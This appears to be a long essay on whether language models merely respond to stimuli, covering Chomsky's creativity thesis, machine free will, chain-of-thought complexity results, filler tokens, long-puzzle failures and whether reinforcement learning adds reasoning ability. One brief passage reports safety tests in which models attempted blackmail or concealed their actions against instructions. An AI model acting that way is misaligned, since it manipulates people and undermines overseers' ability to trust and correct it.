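A better argument for the claim than Carchidi's is that researchers can run a model again. They can fix the seed, crop the wallpaper out of the photograph, and see whether the remark changes. Such comparisons can identify the features that control an answer without relying on hindsight. Nobody can do the same with a person, because that would require returning them to the exact state they were in before a remark and showing them a different painting.

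Experimenters can copy and rerun a language model, which they can't do with a person. This makes the causes of a model's words much easier to investigate. But the difference is in what experimenters can do to a speaker, and if they could copy and rerun a person, they might find the person's remarks just as traceable.

### Is stimulus-freedom a finding about people?

Chomsky's evidence was that nobody can predict what people will say from their surroundings. This shows that the surroundings alone do not determine the words, but the surroundings and the state of the speaker's brain together might. The term "stimulus-free" makes it easy to confuse the claim that a remark has no identifiable trigger with the much stronger claim that it has no cause. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* notes that Chomsky uses the term interchangeably with "uncaused", but failing to predict a remark can't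 establish that it has no cause.

Carchidi has two replies. One is that people who insist the causes exist, but are too many and too tangled to find, assume what they need to prove. He is right that they haven't proved it, but neither side has proved its case.

His other, more interesting reply is that tangled causes could explain why speech is hard to predict, just as wind explains why it's hard to predict where a leaf will land, but they don't explain why a person picks, out of all the sentences available, one that others find apt. This was a powerful point for a long time because nobody could name a mechanism that did what speakers do. The linguist Mark Baker argued in 2007 that judging what is appropriate takes abduction, which is reasoning from clues to a plausible explanation. He thought that computation might be unable to do this, which would explain why no program had reproduced the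 creative use of language.

Language models weaken that argument considerably. They are mechanisms with billions of interacting parts that produce apt sentences from an unlimited range, and nobody supposes that their outputs are uncaused. Brains may work quite differently, but it no longer seems reasonable to say that a complex set of causes could not produce apt speech.

A commentary published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in July 2026 goes further. It argues that language models are the first workable scientific models of the creative aspect of language use, and that they undermine Chomsky's view of this aspect as a mystery. The commentary responds to *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), which takes the more moderate position that language models are not a complete theory of language, but that linguists can learn a great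 deal about language from them.

Carchidi raises a doubt about models' linguistic competence, citing work that claims they can't distinguish whether a sentence is grammatical from whether it is likely. In an example from Futrell and Mahowald, the older model GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so it rates the ungrammatical sentence as about 64 times more likely. They reply that even an ideal statistical model would get this result, because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare words. A fair test compares sentences that differ only in their grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". In tests of this kind, GPT-2 preferred the correct verb in all but a few cases.

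In another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski object that language models have explained nothing of theoretical significance about human language. The objection has some force against calling a model an explanation, since if nobody understands how a fluent model works, linguists have to explain the model as well as human language. It has less force against the more modest conclusion that apt speech requires nothing beyond mechanism. Chomsky could accept that conclusion about speech in general and still hold that humans produce their speech in some other way.

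### Better answers, and what makes them fit

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* illustrates the difference between productivity and creativity with OpenAI's reports. In 2019 the company described GPT-2 as far from usable in practice. By 2023 GPT-4 was scoring in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. Carchidi interprets this progress as people adjusting a machine until its outputs suited them. He also argues that even when a model finds a novel and correct mathematical proof, it does so because somebody gave it an input.

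He is right that exam results are no evidence of stimulus-freedom. Passing the bar exam doesn't demonstrate it in a student either, because the questions determine what everyone writes about.

Functional appropriateness is harder to assess. Carchidi uses the term to mean that a model's outputs are regular enough for people to find them meaningful and useful, and that the only question to ask of the model is whether it works or malfunctions. Chomsky's standard for human speech is that other participants recognise a remark as fitting and have corresponding thoughts. A chatbot's replies can meet that standard, as far as a reader of the transcript can tell. Carchidi therefore has to appeal to how the replies came to be fitting, which is that developers collected human judgements and trained the model to satisfy them.

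Children also learn from other people's reactions that a remark was rude or beside the point. If training through approval makes appropriateness merely functional, much of human appropriateness is merely functional too. Carchidi replies, again drawing on Baker, that a child could not learn "how not to be an automaton" from examples, so the basic capacity must be innate. That may be right, but Baker himself says that nobody can specify what the child would have to learn, which makes the claim difficult to test.

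The 2024 article's argument is also partly circular. Part of its evidence that a model's answers fit only functionally is that stimuli control the model, so the claim about fit gives no independent reason to believe the claim about control.

### Could any machine count against the thesis?

It is hard to find behaviour that would show that a machine does more than respond. If it refuses to answer, its programmers arranged for that. If it acts at random, its acts are not suited to the situation. In safety tests, models have attempted blackmail or concealed what they were doing, against their instructions. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* classes such models as malfunctioning and their behaviour as a product of the test environment. Agents that chat among themselves on a website built for them do so because people signed them up.

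Each of these replies is plausible by itself, but they leave it unclear what a machine would have to do to count as doing more than responding. Whatever a program does follows from its weights, inputs and random draws, so anyone with a full record can trace an action back to an input. If that is enough to make the action a mere response, then every possible program only responds to stimuli, and we learn nothing about language models in particular by finding that they do too.

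If a user's request makes everything an agent does afterwards a response, then some standard examples of self-initiated human action are responses too. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and researchers have treated movements like these as self-initiated ever since. Yet the volunteers would not have been flexing their wrists if Libet had not asked them to.

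Carchidi acknowledges the difficulty, calling the search for this kind of creativity in machines that people prompt and direct "nearly self-defeating". He doesn't think it is hopeless, because one can imagine a machine that, once built, acts without prompts, programmed instructions or repairs and still makes sense to people. That gives the thesis some content, though he doesn't say how long such a machine would have to run, or how an observer would tell an apt remark from a merely useful one.

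A fairer test would give judges the same information about the machine and the person. They would see the surroundings and hear the conversation so far, without access to logs, weights or brain scans, and try to predict the next remark. If they predicted the machine's remarks no better than the person's, the machine would be as stimulus-free as the person by the standard Chomsky used in 1959. This result would not show that either speaker's remarks were uncaused.

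### Free will without uncaused action

Other philosophers don't require uncaused action. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a machine has free will in what he calls a pragmatic sense if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an agent that has intentions, can choose between alternatives and controls what it does. He thinks we should look for those reasons rather than for indeterminism or unpredictability. The approach comes from Daniel Dennett, who held that it can be legitimate to explain a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, whatever the system is made of.

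Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies this approach to agents built on language models and concludes that they have "functional free will". According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he thinks a system has alternatives if its internal processes, such as deliberation and foresight, make more than one course of action possible, and it doesn't have to escape causality. His two cases are an imaginary military drone and Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager sets itself tasks, writes small programs to carry them out, and revises those programs when they fail. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he finds all three conditions satisfied.

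Carchidi and Martela disagree less than it appears. Voyager's developers told it to discover as many different things as possible, and everything it does in the game can be traced to that instruction. Carchidi takes this as enough to show that Voyager only responds to a stimulus. Martela doesn't, because the instruction doesn't specify whether to dig for iron or build a shelter next, and the agent works that out from its situation. Both descriptions of Voyager are accurate, but they rely on different standards of freedom, and a fully determined system can meet Martela's.

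Martela's standard may be too easy to meet. People find it useful to say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. If free will depended only on usefulness to an observer, a system would lose it as soon as somebody found a better way to predict its behaviour. List can reply that goals explain things that a calculation of every step leaves out. If the nearest tree disappears, Voyager will probably make different movements to get its wood from another one, and someone who knows its goal can predict this without tracing any tokens. Researchers can test this by putting obstacles in an agent's way and seeing whether its behaviour still leads to the same result. This argument is much weaker for a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

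### Sampling and choosing

Moral responsibility sets a higher standard. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that no system that works by generating one token after another can be morally responsible for what it produces. He says responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to something, and that commitment requires both states that mean something to the agent itself and the ability to regard its actions as its own. He thinks language models have neither.

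Keshet compares a language model to a thermometer that reads 22 °C. The reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. If it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought meant something to them. Random sampling doesn't change this, because it makes an output less predictable without giving it an author.

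Keshet extends this to reasoning models. Some systems generate several chains of thought and return the most common answer. He points out that counting answers is different from weighing the reasons for them. That is true, but we can infer little from it about what happens inside each chain, where a model may find an error in one step and drop the conclusion that depended on it. Whether this amounts to responding to reasons is the question in dispute, and Keshet holds that it is still statistical pattern generation.

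Keshet's account of how models work is also out of date in one respect. He writes that models sample only when answering, never during training. This is true of ordinary next-token training, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by having it generate answers and rewarding the correct ones. A model trained this way has learned from the results of its own outputs as well as from human text. That doesn't give it commitments, but it means Keshet can't rule them out by describing how models learn to imitate text.

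Keshet also dismisses functionalism too quickly. Functionalism is the view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role inside a system. He objects that matching inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. Functionalists can agree, because their view is about the organisation between input and output. Block's imaginary table of conversations, for example, matches a person's outputs without having that organisation.

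Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, that does not mean models only respond to stimuli. A dog can start a game without anyone prompting it, and few people hold dogs morally responsible.

Keshet's most convincing example concerns consistency. A model may produce an argument for keeping promises in one conversation and an argument for breaking them in another, without reconciling the two. A person might also contradict themselves, but a friend could bring up the earlier conversation and ask which position they meant. A standard model has no record of the earlier conversation in a new session, though a scaffold could save its positions and check new answers against them. Keshet would still ask whether the saved positions meant anything to the model, and he does not describe a test that would answer this.

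## What does writing out intermediate steps let a model compute?

Rereading saved text changes what a model can calculate, whether or not the text means anything to it. A competent model can work out that 17 × 6 − 25 is 77 in one pass, so it doesn't need to write down 102 first. But some problems get harder as the input grows, until no network with a given number of layers can solve them in a single pass. A network with the same number of layers can still solve them if it writes out its work. Computer scientists have proved several results of this kind, some of which rest on a conjecture that most in the field believe.

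### Why one pass is shallow

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. Layer 41 can use whatever layer 40 produced at the same position or an earlier one, but nothing from layer 40 can go back to layer 1, so the number of layers fixes the serial depth of the pass. A longer prompt adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, not layers.

Writing a token gets around this limit. If layer 40 computes 102 and the model writes it down, the next pass receives "102" at the first layer, so every layer can work on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

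TC0 is the class of problems that a wide but shallow circuit can solve. A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and puts out a single zero or one. The circuit may have a great many gates, but a signal must get from input to output in a fixed number of steps, however long the input is. Formally, a yes-or-no problem is in TC0 if there are circuits C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, and constants d and k, such that:

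- Cₙ gives the right answer for every input of length n
- Cₙ has at most about nᵏ gates
- no path through Cₙ passes through more than d gates, whatever n is
- every gate is an AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY gate, and can take any number of inputs

A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so these circuits can count. They can also multiply and divide long numbers.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) starts from their earlier proof that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits, just enough to keep track of positions in an input of length n. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought point to the same limit.

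Real hardware stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16. Li and colleagues prove that this limits a transformer to an even smaller class, AC0, which has no MAJORITY gates. It was already known that AC0 circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. A model can do this by writing "odd" or "even" after each digit, so the advantage of writing out steps is proven for fixed-precision networks without relying on a conjecture.

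All of these results apply to inputs that grow without limit while the network's depth stays the same, so we can't use them to predict the input length at which a particular model will start to fail.

### Tracking five objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5, and a model receives a list of swaps. It has to work out the final order. If it writes the arrangement after each swap, the task is easy:

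| Swap the objects in places | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 3 | D E B C A |

Each new line depends only on the line above it and one swap. There are just 120 possible arrangements, so each could be a single token, and a list of n swaps would take n equally hard written steps.

In one pass, the model can't work out the first arrangement before starting on the second, but it can combine swaps in pairs. Together, the first two swaps move the object in place 1 to place 5, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 5 to 2. The last two swaps move 1 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. Combining these two results gives D E B C A without computing the arrangements in between. This takes two rounds of pairing for four swaps, three for eight, and ten for about 1,000. The number of rounds keeps growing slowly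 as swaps are added, while the number of layers is fixed.

Perhaps some cleverer method needs only a fixed number of rounds. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. Five is the smallest number of objects that gives this result. If TC0 circuits could track these rearrangements for lists of any length, they could solve every problem in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 are different, but nobody has proved it, and the swap example depends on this conjecture for networks with log n bits of precision.

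The conjecture matters less in practice than it might seem to. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes only 20 rounds. If one or two layers could handle each round, a network with dozens of layers might be deep enough for any list that fits in its context. But the network would also have to learn the pairing during training, and written steps are much easier to learn.

Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on lists of rearrangements of five objects. Some networks wrote the arrangement after each step. The written steps also give a network more correct answers to learn from, which could explain any advantage, so Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate arrangements while reading the list, without writing them down and rereading them. These networks mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing at random among five objects. The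 networks that wrote their steps solved the task, even with few layers. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow networks trained to predict the intermediate results did well on lists of reasonable length without writing anything, as the theory predicts.

### How computing power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal ask how much a transformer gains if the length of its chain of thought grows with the length n of the input:

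| Steps written | What transformers can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Cannot track swaps of five objects, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need a working memory of about log n bits | Cannot tell whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets, if L ≠ NL |
| About n | All regular languages, meaning everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise | Can track the swaps |
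| Up to nᶜ, for any constant c | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Can find the route, in about n² steps |

NL is the class of problems that a machine with the same small memory as L could solve if it always guessed right. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10 steps, n is 1,000, and n² is a million. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

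Their general result, for t written steps and leaving out logarithmic factors, is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that transformers can solve with t written steps. To prove the first inclusion, that CoT(t) contains TIME(t), Merrill and Sabharwal design a transformer that imitates the machine. For each of the machine's steps, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer never writes out the whole tape. To find what a square on the tape contains, it uses attention to look up the last symbol written there.

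Li and colleagues prove a similar result with circuits. A transformer with T written steps can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can, because each token can record the output of one gate, and later passes can look up the outputs they need. Fixed precision is enough, but the vectors must grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input.

Their work also shows why a very short chain adds so little. If each of T tokens is a zero or a one, there are 2ᵀ possible chains. When T is log₂ n, there are only n chains, so a wide circuit can check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. With n tokens there are 2ⁿ chains, far too many to check this way.

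The proofs make assumptions that real models don't quite satisfy. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine uses log n bits of precision and attention that averages evenly over the positions it selects. It also assumes that a position can't attend to itself and that each layer can normalise part of a vector separately from the rest. Their upper limits hold with or without these changes to the architecture. Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths. Both papers show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

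In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove a result that doesn't depend on conjectures about complexity classes. For chains at least as long as the input, letting the number of steps grow even slightly faster with input length makes new problems solvable. Some problems with inputs of length n can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in about n. They argue that if the extra steps added nothing, padding the input with blank symbols could show that much longer chains add nothing either. This would eventually contradict a 1965 theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't give a natural example.

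*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that transformers with a chain of thought of unlimited length can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. This applies only to an idealised model, because a real model's context is limited.

### Dots in place of words

A chain of thought gives a model more computation as well as useful intermediate results to read. To separate the two, researchers can replace the words with meaningless filler. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early experiment that replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest real chain collected for the question. If the extra computation were responsible for the improvement in answers, the dots should have helped too. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that in tests of this kind, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better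 with filler than when they answered immediately.

Pfau and colleagues then looked for tasks on which dots could help. In one task, a network has to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a row of digits, which are added position by position, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. A small four-layer transformer learned to solve this perfectly with dots before its answer, but failed without them, even after five times as much training.

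The dots work here because the task splits into independent parts. At each dot, the network can add one pair of items, and at the end it can check whether any third item completes a pair. But the network learned to do this only when its training also included written chains that split the task in the same way. It didn't learn to use the dots from chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

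Dots still can't replace written steps on problems like the swaps. The model gets no information from rereading a dot, and a partial result from layer 40 at one dot is available only to layers above 40 at the next dot. Adding dots lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't let it do more steps in sequence. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer stays inside TC0 with any polynomial number of dots.

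More recent models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 tokens of counting nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together, from 18 to 34 per cent. They found similar effects in models with public weights:

| Task | Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
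|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add a given one | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so Brauer and colleagues suppressed its chain of thought for this test. Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped about equally. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help. Another large model, Qwen 3, improved slightly on one task but not on addition.

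Brauer and colleagues also applied a logit lens to the models, which converts a layer's activations into the tokens they most resemble. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With dots as filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. This fits the theory well, because filler seems to give the model more room within one ordinary pass, while writing out steps lets it compute them one after another.

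The activations at the dots also affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one addition question into another, and the model then gave the first question's answer 13 per cent of the time. In other tests, they decoded the hidden intermediate values with 82 to 94 per cent accuracy. A computation that doesn't appear in the text can therefore still be explained, at least on tasks this simple.

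### When long chains fail

A model may have enough written steps for a problem and still get it wrong. The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, rearranging blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river under rules about who can be together.

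Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with its predecessor V3. They collected 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. In one comparison, they gave the models with and without long reasoning the same total number of tokens, so those without it could make more attempts.

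On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better, even with equal token budgets. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Close to that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help.

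Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, that the tests treated limits on output length as failures of reasoning. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks. One model stopped partway through and wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The token limit explains failures on very tall towers, but most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. He suggests that they stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have left.

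Lawsen also noticed that some of the river puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat that holds four people can get any number of pairs across, but one that holds three can take at most five pairs. Apple's original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and Apple counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and all towers above 12 disks. They point out that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. So their main finding still holds after the corrections, although it needs an explanation.

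A small error rate on each move could explain much of this apparently sudden collapse. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model that gets 99.99 per cent of its moves right has only a 44 per cent chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. The same reasoning fits Apple's figures quite well. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2 per cent of attempts, which corresponds to an error on about one move in 150 if errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the expected success rate drops to about 3 per cent with nine disks and about 0.1 per cent with ten.

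*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this view. It describes a version of the puzzle with randomly relabelled disks, so that models couldn't rely on memorised solutions. Accuracy fell in the same way, and a mathematical model in which small errors accumulate fitted the results. Errors can accumulate even without random sampling, because the most probable token can be wrong. So this explanation is compatible with DeepSeek-R1's collapse at temperature zero, which Shojaee and colleagues had cited as evidence that random sampling was not to blame.

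A constant error rate can't explain all of these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, and on the river puzzle it usually went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that solutions to larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, the models relied partly on familiar solutions, not just on the rules in the prompt.

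### Solving the puzzle with a program

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In what he calls preliminary tests, they did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas a list of the moves would have had 32,767 entries. The models clearly had a compact rule for the puzzle, but the tests don't show that they could follow it for 32,767 steps, because an ordinary computer carries out those steps when it runs the program.

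Khan and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter for the river puzzle. Without it, o4-mini failed even solvable cases, such as five pairs with a three-person boat, and sometimes labelled them impossible. When o4-mini could use the interpreter, it found that its first plan failed, tried another and solved the puzzle for 20 pairs with a four-person boat. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tool but carried out a faulty plan without detecting the error. The interpreter helped o4-mini partly because it returned test results to the context, where later passes could use them.

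Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves, just as a teacher asks students to integrate by hand while knowing that software can do it. That is a fair aim, and Khan and colleagues' results suggest that o4-mini often couldn't carry out the steps without tools. But people also make mistakes when they work through hundreds of steps by hand, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason.

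These limits depend on the system and will change. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) again found a limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 when they had to write the whole solution at once. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents a system that solves the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. At ten tokens a move, the solution would take about ten million tokens, so a system has to divide the work among many calls. The models in Apple's tests and the replies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

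Writing out intermediate steps lets a network of fixed depth compute a much wider class of functions. By the composition argument, the result is still a function of the network's weights, its input and chance.

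## Does reasoning training create new abilities or draw out existing ones?

Theorems about written steps show that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them. DeepSeek trained its base model V3 by rewarding correct answers, and the resulting model solves many problems that V3 usually gets wrong. Training may have given the model a new ability, or it may only have made the model reliable at solving problems V3 could already solve. On the ability reading, only a new ability counts as going beyond what was built in.

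### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Each round has four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several responses, often eight or more, with random sampling.
2. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
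3. The training software adjusts the weights so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The next round starts with the adjusted model.

Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it can learn only from successes it happens to produce. In GRPO, the variant DeepSeek used, a problem has no useful effect on the weights if every response to it fails, because no response is better than the average. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight responses includes a success only about 8 per cent of the time.

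This is a good reason to expect that training mostly strengthens what a model can already do. It isn't conclusive, because the responses in round 1,000 come from a model that 999 earlier rounds have changed. That model may happen to produce solutions that the base model never would.

### Counting successes over many tries

To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, then

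pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1 per cent, the model will almost certainly fail on any single try, but pass@256 is about 92 per cent.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n responses, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no correct one. Suppose one response in four is correct and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain no correct response, so the estimate is 50 per cent. Putting p = 1/4 into the first formula would give 44 per cent. That shortcut is too low on average, whereas the second formula is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

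A trained model can be ahead at k = 1 and behind at k = 256. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| Model | Success per try on problem A | Success per try on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who asks only once. But training has not enabled it to solve any new problems, and it can no longer solve one that it could solve before.

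### The case for drawing out

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model from Meta. On all six sets of problems, the trained models solved more at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at k = 128. Another trained model started nearly 30 per cent ahead of its base model but still lost its lead.

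Yue and colleagues saw the same trend in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. Training makes a model's responses less varied, which could explain the fall, so the researchers also sampled the trained model with more randomness. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead.

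Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most typical responses. They conclude that all the trained model's lines of reasoning were already present in the base model. But this test covered only two competition problems, with 16 responses from each model, so it is weak evidence for a claim about all the trained model's reasoning.

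Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. So later training can add abilities to these models, and the limit that Yue and colleagues found applies to reinforcement learning as people practised it at the time. They leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

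### The case for new abilities

When k is large, a model can get a problem right by guessing. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model solved 25 that it got right less than 5 per cent of the time, and it produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. On AIME, it solved seven such problems and produced a valid chain for five of the six they could judge clearly. So guessing doesn't explain most of these successes, although the AIME sample is tiny.

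Wen and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure, CoT-pass@k, that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Another language model judges the reasoning. By this measure, a model trained by reinforcement learning kept its lead over the base model on AIME problems, even at large k. This is a fairer test of reasoning than checking answers alone, provided that the judge is reliable.

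Longer training also changes the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They report that it solved some kinds of problem that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it made, and that the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model had already learned from R1's chains of thought, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can add to an existing reasoning model, which is slightly different from creating one.

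Sun and colleagues (2025) studied programming puzzles that a base model never solved in 128 tries. Rewarding only complete solutions would have taught it nothing, so they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After a long stretch with almost no complete solutions, the model's success rate rose abruptly to nearly perfect. Partial credit let the training reinforce progress before the model had solved a whole puzzle. Starting with easier problems could do the same, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues from this kind of training that models can gain new abilities.

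These results are largely consistent. Short training on ordinary mathematics seems to make a model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve, while long training, or training that rewards intermediate progress, can enable it to solve problems on which the base model shows no success.

### Getting the same performance without training

If a base model already has the ability, it should be possible to bring it out without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by choosing among whole responses, favouring those to which the base model assigns the highest probability.

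Karan and Du raise the probability of each whole response to a power, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose, in an invented example, that a response can begin in two ways. The first leads to ten possible responses with a probability of 6 per cent each, and the second to a single response with a probability of 40 per cent. Lowering the temperature makes the first beginning more likely, because its responses total 60 per cent. Raising whole responses to a power of 4 instead makes the single response about 200 times as likely as the other ten combined. Karan and Du report that base models sampled in this way nearly match models trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them, though each answer takes more computation.

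Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added vectors to a base model's activations to push it towards steps such as checking a result or going back, at moments when a reasoning model would take such a step. On mathematics problems, this closed up to 91 per cent of the gap between the two models, with only about 12 per cent of the tokens steered. Their title gives their interpretation, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. But knowing when to check is part of being able to reason, and the timing came from the reasoning model, so the base model did not have the whole ability on its own.

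### Conversations inside a chain of thought

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied what reasoning models write that other models don't. They collected responses to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and from ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Another language model rated each response for signs of conversation, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a human's.

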